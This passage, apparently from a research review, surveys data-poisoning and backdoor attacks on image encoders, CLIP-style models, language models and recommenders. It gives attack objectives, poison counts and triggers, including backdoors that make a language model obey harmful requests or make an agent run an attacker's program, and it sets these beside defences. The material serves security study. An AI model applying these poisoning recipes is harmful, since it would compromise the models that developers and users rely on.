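DEFUSE works against a wider range of attacks than earlier detectors. The detector by Huang, Erfani and colleagues, which looks for unusual clusters in feature space, did about as well as DEFUSE on the attack that pairs a patch with false captions, but was no better than chance on SSL-Backdoor, CTRL and BLTO.

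The results look worse when poison is rare. If 1 per cent of a training set carried SSL-Backdoor's patch, DEFUSE would discard about 23 clean pictures for every poisoned one it found. Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind, letting each defence discard at most a tenth of the data. Only DEFUSE and the cluster-based detector reduced an attack's success to 10 per cent or less, and only for the patch with false captions. The extra classifier from PatchSearch helped DEFUSE find more of the poison.

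Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the detector and adjusts the test pictures to fool it. They measured how often the detector rates a randomly chosen triggered picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The score dropped to 78 per cent under this attack and recovered to 90 per cent when the defender added random noise to the pictures. The test used only 50 pictures, but it suggests that an informed attacker can weaken DEFUSE without defeating it.

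### Asking other encoders

Separately trained encoders tend to agree about which pictures are similar. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, use this agreement to check a suspect encoder against trusted ones. A small network converts the features from all the encoders into a common form and computes

$$-E = \alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h, h_k) + \beta$$

where h comes from the suspect encoder, the h_k come from K trusted encoders, and α and β are constants that the network learns. Training lowers E when all the features come from the same picture and raises it when the suspect encoder's features come from a different one. A high E is therefore a sign of a trigger. The researchers prove that the average gap in E between the two cases is large if the encoders share a lot of information. The proof covers randomly mismatched features, though, and an attacker can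 choose features more carefully.

The defence can also repair the suspect encoder's features. A second network learns to remove noise from them using the trusted encoders' features, and the downstream classifier then uses the cleaned version. The main tests used DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2, a successor to CLIP-style models, as the trusted encoders, and clean ImageNet pictures for training.

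The repair reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on image-only encoders from 99.2 to 3.4 per cent. The seven included all the poisoning attacks that did well in Dai and colleagues' comparison. The classifier labelled 66.5 per cent of triggered pictures correctly after the repair, up from 0.6 per cent, and its accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly, to 77.5 per cent. Noisy Alignment still had the highest success rate of the seven, at 18.2 per cent. The success rate of two attacks on models trained with captions fell to zero. The repair was much less effective against evasion attacks, which still succeeded 36.3 per cent of the time on average.

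These are the best results of the three defences, but they depend on encoders the defender can trust. A developer with two such encoders could use one of them instead of the suspect one. The defence makes more sense when the suspect encoder is better at a specialised task, such as reading medical scans, but general-purpose encoders may be less useful for checking it on such tasks.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when an informed attacker also corrupts some of the trusted encoders. The attack never succeeded when all four were clean, or when only one was corrupt and it wasn't SigLIP2. Corrupting SigLIP2 alone raised the success rate to 25.7 per cent. The rate reached 78.2 per cent for one pair that included SigLIP2 and 100 per cent when all four were corrupt. An attacker may not need to break into several companies to corrupt several encoders, because the same poison could reach more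 than one developer if they all collect pictures from the public web.

PoisonedEncoder's basic attack has no trigger, so there is no reason to expect BackdoorIDS to detect it. DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense might, because both look for features that don't fit the picture, such as a speed limit sign's features in a picture of a stop sign. But their experiments on poisoned encoders used only attacks with triggers, so clean fine-tuning and voting remain the defences with direct evidence against the targeted attack.

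## Is a model without labels easier to poison than a labelled classifier?

Attackers who can attach false labels or captions to pictures need very little poison. Attackers who can change only the pictures usually need more, whether or not the data has labels. The amount of poison needed therefore seems to depend more on whether the attacker can write false labels or captions than on whether the victim uses labels.

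### Attacks that falsify labels

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared random false labels with a backdoor on simple classifiers trained on 8,000 pictures of handwritten digits or clothes. False labels on 20 per cent of the digits lowered logistic regression's accuracy from 90 to 83 per cent. A random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, lost less than one percentage point.

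The backdoor was a small white square in the corner of some pictures, all labelled as the same class. With 5 per cent of the data poisoned, the square made the classifiers choose that class at least 96.7 per cent of the time. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 0.7 percentage points.

This recipe comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used stickers the size of a Post-it note to make a classifier read stop signs as speed limit signs. The classifier misread 90 to 94 per cent of the stop signs with stickers, depending on the sticker. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the classifier called it a speed limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. However, the attacker in *BadNets* trains the model for a customer and can adjust the training settings, which someone who only contributes data can't do.

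Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who knows neither the model nor its training data. They trained a face-recognition model on about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. To make the model recognise one person as another, they added five pictures that resembled a photograph of the first person and were labelled with the second person's name. This worked in all ten trials, even though they counted only answers in which the model was at least 85 per cent confident.

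A backdoor that worked for anyone wearing certain sunglasses needed 57 poisoned pictures and succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers made the glasses faint in the training pictures to hide them, 57 pictures were still enough for purple sunglasses, but the attack using large black-framed glasses succeeded only 7 per cent of the time. With 577 pictures, every pattern they tried worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

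### Attacks that leave the labels correct

A person who checks the labels may notice that a face has the wrong name. Clean-label attacks avoid this by changing pictures so slightly that a reviewer will still label them correctly. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this by feature collision. To have an aeroplane classified as a frog, the attacker starts with a frog picture b and looks for a picture x that minimises

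$$\lVert f(x) - f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b\rVert^2$$

where t is the aeroplane picture and f gives a picture's features. The first term makes the features resemble the aeroplane's, and the second keeps the picture looking like a frog. A reviewer labels it "frog", and a classifier that learns this label is likely to put the aeroplane on the frog side of its boundary too.

With a frozen encoder and a classifier that separated dogs from fish, one poisoned picture in a training set of 1,801 was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials. The conditions favoured the attack because the classifier had 2,048 adjustable weights and could fit every training picture, including the poisoned one. The attack is harder when the whole network is trained, because the network can learn to give a poisoned picture of a frog the features of a frog again. In that setting, Shafahi and colleagues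 needed about 50 poisoned pictures, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and succeeded up to 60 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a method that works better on networks trained from scratch. If the attacker could add the target picture with the wrong label, ordinary training would do the rest. Since a clean-label attacker can't, they alter other pictures to have the same effect on training. They choose pictures that already belong to the wanted class and make small changes Δ that minimise

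$$1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta L(x^{t}, y^{\mathrm{adv}}),\; \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i)\Big)$$

The first gradient is the one the target $x^t$ would produce with the wrong label $y^{\mathrm{adv}}$. The second is the sum of the gradients from the P poisoned pictures with their correct labels.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the mislabelled target would produce the gradient (3, 4). If the poisoned pictures together produce (4, 3), the cosine similarity between the two gradients is 0.96. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so a step of 0.01 times (4, 3) lowers the loss on the mislabelled target by about 0.24, even though that target isn't in the training data.

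The attacker computes the changes on one trained model, but they have to work on the victim's model, which will have different parameters and may be trained on randomly cropped and flipped pictures. On CIFAR-10, random crops and flips cut the success rate from 100 to 32.5 per cent, but it rose to 91 per cent when the attacker simulated them while making the poison. On ImageNet, changing 0.05 per cent of the pictures, or about 650, got one chosen picture misclassified 80 per cent of the time. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models without showing customers how. The attacker's chosen label came first in one run out of five and was among the top five answers in every run.

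### Many attacks weakened in a common test

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reran several clean-label attacks under the same conditions. They first reproduced four attacks roughly as their designers had tested them, then changed one condition at a time. Random crops and flips during training reduced feature collision's success rate from 92 to 51 per cent. When the target photograph was flipped left to right, the attack succeeded only 7 per cent of the time. Some of the supposedly clean pictures were badly distorted, including one of a cat that was no longer recognisable.

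The benchmark allows the attacker to change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The attacker can alter 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for networks trained from scratch, and 25 of 2,500 for frozen encoders. Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope are refinements of feature collision that surround the target with several poisoned pictures in feature space.

| Attack | Original conditions | Trained from scratch | Frozen encoder, known to attacker | Frozen encoder, unknown to attacker |
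|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 1.3% | 22% | 7% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 0.7% | 33% | 7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1.0% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 2.7% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Bullseye Polytope | not rerun | 2.3% | 85% | 8.5% |
| Witches' Brew | not rerun | 26% | not tested | not tested |

Apart from Witches' Brew, the attacks did little better than chance against networks trained from scratch. A classifier with 90 per cent accuracy would give the attacker's chosen label by mistake about 1 per cent of the time if it spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes. The ranking also depends on the dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope reached 44 per cent and Witches' Brew 32 per cent.

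The benchmark doesn't cover attacks that falsify labels. *BackdoorBench* (2024) does, and tests 12 backdoor attacks against 16 defences. Most defences removed the *BadNets* backdoor easily but had more trouble with a trigger blended faintly over the whole image.

Poisoning more of the data didn't always help the attacker. Several defences that fine-tune the model on clean pictures worked much better when 10 per cent of the data was poisoned than when 5 per cent was. The benchmark's explanation is that the less poisoned model already classified 99 per cent of the fine-tuning pictures correctly, so fine-tuning hardly changed it. The more heavily poisoned model classified only 92 per cent correctly and changed more.

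### Who checks the data, and what the attacker controls

The settings also differ in how hard it is to get poison past the victim and in what the attacker controls afterwards.

| Training data | What the attacker writes | Who checks it | Control over the final task | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with false labels | Picture and label | Often the people who label the data | Direct, since the label is the model's output | Usually one |
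| Pictures with correct labels | Picture | Often the people who label the data | Partial, since someone else assigns the label | Usually one |
| Pictures without labels | Picture | Usually only automatic filters | None | Any classifier built on the encoder |
| Pictures with captions | Picture and caption | Usually only automatic filters | None, but the attacker can name the wanted class | Classifiers and searches built on the model |
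| Clicks and ratings | A fake user's history | Automatic screening of accounts | Direct, since the model recommends the items | One recommender |

Human review is the clearest advantage of labelled data. The face-recognition attack needs an insider on the team that collects the data, or labels that nobody checks, while an attacker who poisons web pictures needs neither. Review may not stop every attack on an encoder, though, because joined pictures like those in PoisonedEncoder also occur naturally on the web. Liu and colleagues found examples through Google.

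A poisoned encoder can affect more systems than a poisoned labelled classifier, but it gives the attacker less control. The attacker can only shift a picture's features and hope that a later classifier mislabels the picture, which Carlini and Terzis regard as the main reason contrastive models are harder to attack.

Labelled classifiers can pass on a backdoor too, because developers reuse them as encoders. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their poisoned American street-sign model on clean Swedish signs, the retrained model was 74.9 per cent accurate on ordinary signs and 61.6 per cent accurate on signs with the trigger. The backdoor survived the retraining, but its effect was much weaker.

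### Do unlabelled models need less poison?

The table compares attacks by how much poison they used. "One picture" means that the attacker wanted a particular unaltered picture misclassified.

| What the attacker writes | Attack | Dataset | Goal | Poison | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | Chen and colleagues | 600,000 faces | One picture | 5 (0.0008%) | 100% |
| False labels | Chen and colleagues | 600,000 faces | Backdoor | 57 (0.01%) | about 90% |
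| False labels | Khan and Abusaqer | 8,000 digits | Backdoor | 400 (5%) | 98.6–100% |
| Pictures, correct labels | Shafahi and colleagues | 1,801 dogs and fish, frozen encoder | One picture | 1 (0.06%) | 100% |
| Pictures, correct labels | Geiping and colleagues | ImageNet | One picture | about 650 (0.05%) | 80% |
| Pictures, correct labels | Witches' Brew, rerun by Schwarzschild and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | One picture | 500 (1%) | 26% |
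| Pictures, no labels | Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | One picture | 500 (1%) | 50–90% |
| Pictures, no labels | Liu and colleagues | ImageNet | One picture | about 13,000 (1%) | 70% |
| Pictures, no labels | SSL-Backdoor | ImageNet-100 | Backdoor | about 650 (0.5%) | 9–29% |
| Pictures, no labels | BLTO, rerun by Dai and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Backdoor | 500 (1%) | 91–93% |
| False captions | Carlini and Terzis | 3 million pairs | One picture | 3 (0.0001%) | 40% |
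| False captions | Carlini and Terzis | 3 million pairs | Backdoor | 300 (0.01%) | 50% |
| False clicks | DDSP | Amazon beauty products | Promote an item | 224 fake users (1%) | In the top ten of 4.3% of users |

Carlini and Terzis base their claim that caption attacks need "orders of magnitude fewer injections" on a figure of 1 per cent for clean-label attacks, for which they cite two papers. One describes SSL-Backdoor, which attacks self-supervised models, so it does not show how much poison a labelled classifier needs. The other, by Shafahi and colleagues, describes attacks that used about 0.1 per cent or less.

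Caption poisoning is more fairly compared with attacks that use false labels. The sunglasses backdoor used the same share of poison as the caption backdoor, and its success rate fell between those of the original caption test and a later one. To target a single picture, both kinds of attack needed only a handful of poisoned examples. On these figures, poisoning through captions takes about as little data as poisoning through labels. The claim holds better against attacks on pictures alone, with or without labels, which mostly used between 0.05 and 1 per cent poison.

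The amounts in the table are the ones researchers chose to test, so less poison might have worked. Khan and Abusaqer tried nothing below 5 per cent, and *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a comparison of defences, used 1, 5 and 10 per cent. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against comparing percentages across datasets of different sizes, because an attack's success can change with dataset size even at the same percentage.

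### Same dataset, same number of pictures

Comparing only attacks that altered 500 CIFAR-10 pictures removes some of these problems. In the benchmark, two clean-label backdoors succeeded against labelled classifiers 1.0 and 2.7 per cent of the time. Under the same limit on changes, BLTO succeeded against contrastive encoders more than 84 per cent of the time.

This suggests that an attacker who can change only pictures may do better against a model trained without labels than against a labelled classifier. Dai and colleagues state that backdoors are harder to plant in contrastive learning because the attacker can't manipulate labels. That is a good argument when the comparison is with an attack that uses false labels, but not when it is with a clean-label attack, which doesn't change labels either.

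The evidence is still weak, because the attacks differ in other ways. BLTO is newer, and its designers trained its trigger on a simulated victim. Its trigger also covers the whole test image, while the benchmark allows only a 5-by-5-pixel patch.

Such rules strongly affect the results of attacks on a single picture. PoisonedEncoder did better on CIFAR-10 than Witches' Brew did in the benchmark, but its joined pictures are easy to spot. When Geiping and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 steps, Witches' Brew succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

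### Does it matter who writes the learning signal?

The overall pattern may arise because poisoning is easier and more reliable when the attacker supplies the signal the model learns from, such as a label, caption or click, than when the attacker can change only the picture. This is an inference from the results above, and none of these studies tests it directly.

The mathematics of Witches' Brew suggests why it might be true. A mislabelled copy of the target produces exactly the gradient the attacker wants throughout the victim's training. An attacker who can't set the label has to imitate that gradient with other pictures, and the imitation becomes less accurate as the victim's parameters change. An attacker who poisons unlabelled pictures depends on the random crops falling in the right places.

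Attackers of recommender systems write the clicks that the model learns from, but this control is evidently not enough to guarantee an effective attack. DDSP's 224 fake users reached about 960 real users, while in the sharpness-aware attack on Amazon's book data, about 526 fake users reached only about 16 additional real users.

One reason may be that these attackers can add clicks only from their own accounts. Those clicks affect real users only if the model treats the fake and real accounts as similar, whereas a false label is attached directly to the picture the attacker wants misread.

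AlignPoison supports this narrower explanation. Its fake histories had little effect until they included a popular item just before the target. The attack then worked on people who had just chosen that item, because the false link applied directly to them. An attacker may therefore need little poison when they can attach the false answer to something that will later be in the model's input.

Some results don't fit even this version. Shafahi and colleagues needed only one correctly labelled picture, although their frozen encoder and small training set made the task unusually easy. Carlini's blended pictures often worked with 0.1 per cent poison and no false labels, perhaps because they use the victim's labels. BLTO is reliable even though its attacker changes only pictures. The faint black-framed glasses mostly failed despite their false labels.

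On ImageNet, Witches' Brew used about a twentieth as many poisoned pictures as PoisonedEncoder, although neither attacker writes a label. A clean-label attacker can still predict the label, because a reviewer will label a picture of a dog as a dog, and this may be nearly as useful as writing it. Liu and colleagues tried only one poisoning rate on ImageNet, so PoisonedEncoder might have worked with far fewer pictures.

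A direct test would use one dataset, one network design and one trigger. Researchers would train the network with false labels, with correct labels and without labels, and reduce the number of poisoned pictures in each case until the attack stopped working.

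## Does a larger dataset dilute the poison?

Three false captions among 3 million were enough to make a CLIP model mislabel a chosen picture 40 per cent of the time. To match that rate in a dataset of 400 million, an attacker would need 400 false captions if the attack depends on the poison's share of the data, but still only three if it depends on the number of poisoned examples.

Collecting more data makes poisoning harder if an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the dataset. But if success depends on the number of poisoned examples, collecting more data makes poisoning easier, because the attacker needs no more examples than before and a larger crawl takes in more pages that the attacker can write to.

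The simulated attack on LAION-400M leaves open whether a larger dataset dilutes the poison. It used 1,000 poisoned pictures per target and succeeded for six of ten targets. That is roughly what one would expect if the poison's share of the dataset matters, but the researchers didn't report trying only three pictures per target.

### Shrinking the clean data

Carlini and Terzis tested dilution with their patch backdoor. Training on larger datasets would have cost too much, so they kept the number of poisoned pictures fixed and made the dataset smaller. They trained eight models per setting and judged the backdoor by how similar the models' embeddings of patched pictures were.

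With 300 poisoned pictures, the backdoor was about as strong in a dataset of 3 million pairs as in one of 50,000, although the poison's share fell from 0.6 to 0.01 per cent. With 75, it was just as strong up to about a million pairs but weaker at two and three million.

Carlini and Terzis conclude that once a dataset contains enough poison, it can grow without weakening the attack. Their figures may also mean that the backdoor needs a minimum share of poisoned pictures, and that 300 pictures never fell below it. Seventy-five pictures in a million is 0.0075 per cent, and 300 pictures would fall to that share only in a dataset of 4 million, larger than any in this test.

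Model size had a clearer effect. The backdoor never worked in a model with 1 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). With 5 million it sometimes worked, and with 30 million it worked every time.

### 250 documents

The best evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters, rather than their share of the dataset, comes from language models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, so the researchers followed a common rule of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter.

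Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the model's perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

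| Parameters | Training text | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The researchers tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so they could have missed an increase of up to 2.5 times in the number needed between the smallest and largest models. The number can't have grown 22 times, as the amount of text did.

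Model size and dataset size rose together in these runs, so two effects could have cancelled out. More clean text may weaken the poison, while a larger model may learn more from each poisoned document. To separate these effects, Souly and colleagues also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well with each amount, but the largest amount was only four times the smallest.

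A second backdoor made a model switch from English to German. The researchers continued training a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters on data that was between 0.1 and 5 per cent poisoned. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, whatever share of the data was poisoned.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But the added examples were harmless instructions. The examples that compete most directly with the backdoor are refusals of harmful requests, and the experiments always used as many of these as poisoned examples.

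The figure of 250 applies to a simple attack that makes a model print nonsense after a rare, fixed phrase, which does little harm. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it without first fine-tuning the model. They left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison and whether such backdoors survive the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

### After further training

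In that further training, developers usually fine-tune the model on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had already tested whether poison survives both stages in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 per cent of the tokens poisoned.

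Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, and another made it repeat its prompt, which may contain confidential text. The third needed no trigger and made the model prefer one product to another or state a false fact. The fourth attack, meant to make the model obey harmful requests, did not persist. Its trigger often made the model incoherent instead.

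The gibberish attack clearly survived with 0.001 per cent poison, or a million tokens, but not with a tenth of that. This roughly agrees with Souly and colleagues, whose attack failed with about 170,000 poisoned tokens and worked with 420,000. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results alone can't show whether the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned tokens or their number.

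Other experiments disagree about how much of the poisoning survives later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that researchers had planted during fine-tuning. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that later training on harmless tasks can strengthen a backdoor that was almost inactive. A test straight after pretraining may therefore overstate or understate the danger.

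### Harder behaviours need more poison

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models on 100 billion tokens with 0.1 per cent poison, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer.

One trigger was a company's name in a file path, which can appear in an ordinary request. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. The rate was 51.9 per cent for the agent with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent for the one with 0.6 billion. All three trained on the same amounts of clean text and poison, so this is good evidence that larger models are easier to poison, at least in this size range.

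A rare string of symbols was a much less effective trigger, with a rate of 10.5 per cent for the largest agent. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents in a single further run, the rate was 1.4 per cent. Souly and colleagues needed a tenth as many documents, so their figure of 250 is not a universal threshold.

In 161 fine-tuning runs on another agent, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, not their share of the dataset. But no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

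The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the trigger's complexity. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes backdoors that activate only when several specific strings all appear in the prompt. Backdoors with more strings needed more poisoned examples. With ten strings, 10,000 examples were not enough in most runs.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

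Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training data also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they put the patch on test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier called only 9.8 per cent of them a 7.

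Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, clean pictures of 0 to 4 raised this rate to 60.5 per cent. Without those pictures, the classifier could fit the poison by learning to label low digits as 7s, with little need to use the patch. The clean pictures ruled that out and left the patch as the best explanation for the false labels. Adding the same number of clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2 per cent.

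Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The table shows how often the model gave the unwanted kind of answer when the trigger was present.

| Unwanted behaviour | Poison alone | Poison with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answering as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers, such as harmful advice | 6.7% | 15.7% |

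In the first row, the researchers added 100,000 clean examples to 5,000 poisoned ones. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. In the last row, the total stayed at 970 examples, so the mixture contained only about 194 poisoned ones, yet it had a stronger effect.

They explain this with a simple regression model. With $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean ones, the strength of the backdoor on a scale from 0 to 1 is

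$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for clean data that differs only in lacking the trigger. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the values in the paper's illustration, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while unrelated examples leave it at 0.03.

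That matches another of their results. When they replaced the clean examples in the German experiment with general instructions, the effect disappeared. Replacing only half of the clean examples weakened it.

These experiments are weak evidence about pretraining on web data, where poison is much rarer. In the German experiment, the model needed about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones. More clean data weakened the backdoor again once the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example. In Carlini and Terzis's largest dataset, the 300 poisoned pictures averaged only about one per ten batches.

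### Where share still matters

Dilution probably does little to a backdoor because clean data almost never contains the trigger, so training on it doesn't correct the false link. Dilution works better against indiscriminate poison, which clean data can counteract on every input. For example, the noise from He et al. barely affected an encoder when a fifth or fewer of the pictures contained it.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage in language models. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

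$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where ε is the poison's share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If a were 1, halving the share would halve the damage. They compared poisoned and clean models after the same amount of training, however, so the number of poisoned tokens changed along with the share. Both C and a also varied with model size and training time.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a theory of why a small share of poisoned data can be enough for a backdoor. They analysed a single artificial neuron to find how strong a trigger must be when a fraction π of one class is poisoned. The required strength grows in proportion to π^(−1/2) if the model can't learn new features, but only to π^(−1/4) if it can. Spreading the same number of poisoned examples through a dataset of 400 million instead of 3 million would dilute the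 poison 133 times. The trigger would then need to be 3.4 times as strong if the model can learn new features, and 11.5 times as strong if it can't.

In this theory, the poisoned share of the data still matters, but much less in a model that learns its own features, as modern networks do. The calculation assumes unlimited data, so it can't show whether some fixed number of poisoned examples would be enough.

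### An argument that large models can't be secure

In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue that no large model trained on varied user data can be both highly accurate and secure. They assume that the data comes from unverified users, some of them fake; that the model has a huge number of parameters and memorises much of the data; and that honest users differ so greatly that a fake user is hard to tell from an unusual real one.

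Training repeatedly averages the model updates computed from different users' data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore ask how well any method can estimate the average of the honest users' updates without knowing which users are honest.

Suppose that 100 users call for a change of −Δ and one calls for +Δ, and that exactly one of the 101 is fake. If the odd one out is fake, the honest average is −Δ. If it is honest and one of the others is fake, the honest average is −0.98Δ. The data looks the same in both cases, so any method must give the same answer, and that answer is wrong by at least 0.01Δ in one of them. With N users, f of them fake, the worst-case error is at least

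$$\frac{f}{N-f}\,\Delta$$

This bound depends on the share of fake users. If the attacker keeps 100 accounts while the number of honest users grows, the bound shrinks towards zero. El-Mhamdi and colleagues instead assume that fake users remain a constant share, and they point out that Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone.

They also assume that Δ grows with the square root of the number of parameters. With a trillion parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, the squared error is then at least about a million. Spread over all the parameters, that is a typical error of 0.001 in each, compared with users' own values of around 1. An error of this size could be harmless or could hide a backdoor, and the theorem can't be used to tell which.

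El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that training can be made secure when most users are honest and each supplies enough data of the same kind. They argue that this is unrealistic for language, since different people would complete "my name is" differently. But real users rarely split into two opposite camps as they do in the proof, and a method with no worst-case guarantee may still do well on real data.

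The argument from averages to language models is also incomplete. If no method can always find the honest average, no method can secure every possible learning problem, but a particular problem may be easier. In some simple models, such as linear regression, poisoned data can imitate any harmful change to the average, but this has not been shown for large neural networks. The argument is a good reason to distrust promises of complete security, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy a reasonably secure model would lose.

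The theorem doesn't show that very large models are safe either. It gives a minimum for the worst-case error, so that error can be high even when the bound is near zero. Souly and colleagues' backdoors worked when the poison made up less than two parts in a million of the training data.

### Sixty fake accounts or a million?

Recommender studies usually set the number of fake users as a percentage. One per cent of MovieLens-1M's users is about 60 accounts, but 1 per cent of a platform with 100 million users is a million. Only a very large operation could carry out the standard attack on that platform if success depends on the percentage of fake users, but a single person might manage it if success depends on their absolute number.

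The experiments described earlier don't show which of the two is right, because they didn't vary the number of real users while keeping the number of fake ones fixed. Comparing datasets gives a hint. In Huang, Mu and colleagues' tests with 5 per cent fake users, unpopular films reached 2.06 per cent of users on MovieLens-100K (about 47 fake accounts) but only 0.60 per cent on MovieLens-1M (about 300).

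If only the poison's share of the data mattered, the two results should have been similar, and if only the number of poisoned records mattered, the larger dataset should have had the higher result. MovieLens-1M also has more films competing for places in each list, so catalogue size may matter too.

The earlier counting example, though simple, suggests a third possibility: the number of fake users an attacker needs depends on how many real clicks the fake ones must outnumber around a particular item, and only indirectly on the platform's total size. In that example, 60 of the 1,000 people who had chosen item P went on to the most common next item, so 61 fake users could put the attacker's item first. If the platform grows a hundredfold and keeps the same catalogue, the attacker needs 6,001. If the catalogue grows as fast as the number of users, each item may still have about 1,000 people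 choosing it, and 61 fake users are still enough.

The hit ratio can make such an attack look negligible on a large platform, even when it reaches as many people as it would on a small one. If those 61 accounts get an item recommended to 1,000 people, the hit ratio is 10 per cent on a platform with 10,000 users and 0.001 per cent on one with 100 million.
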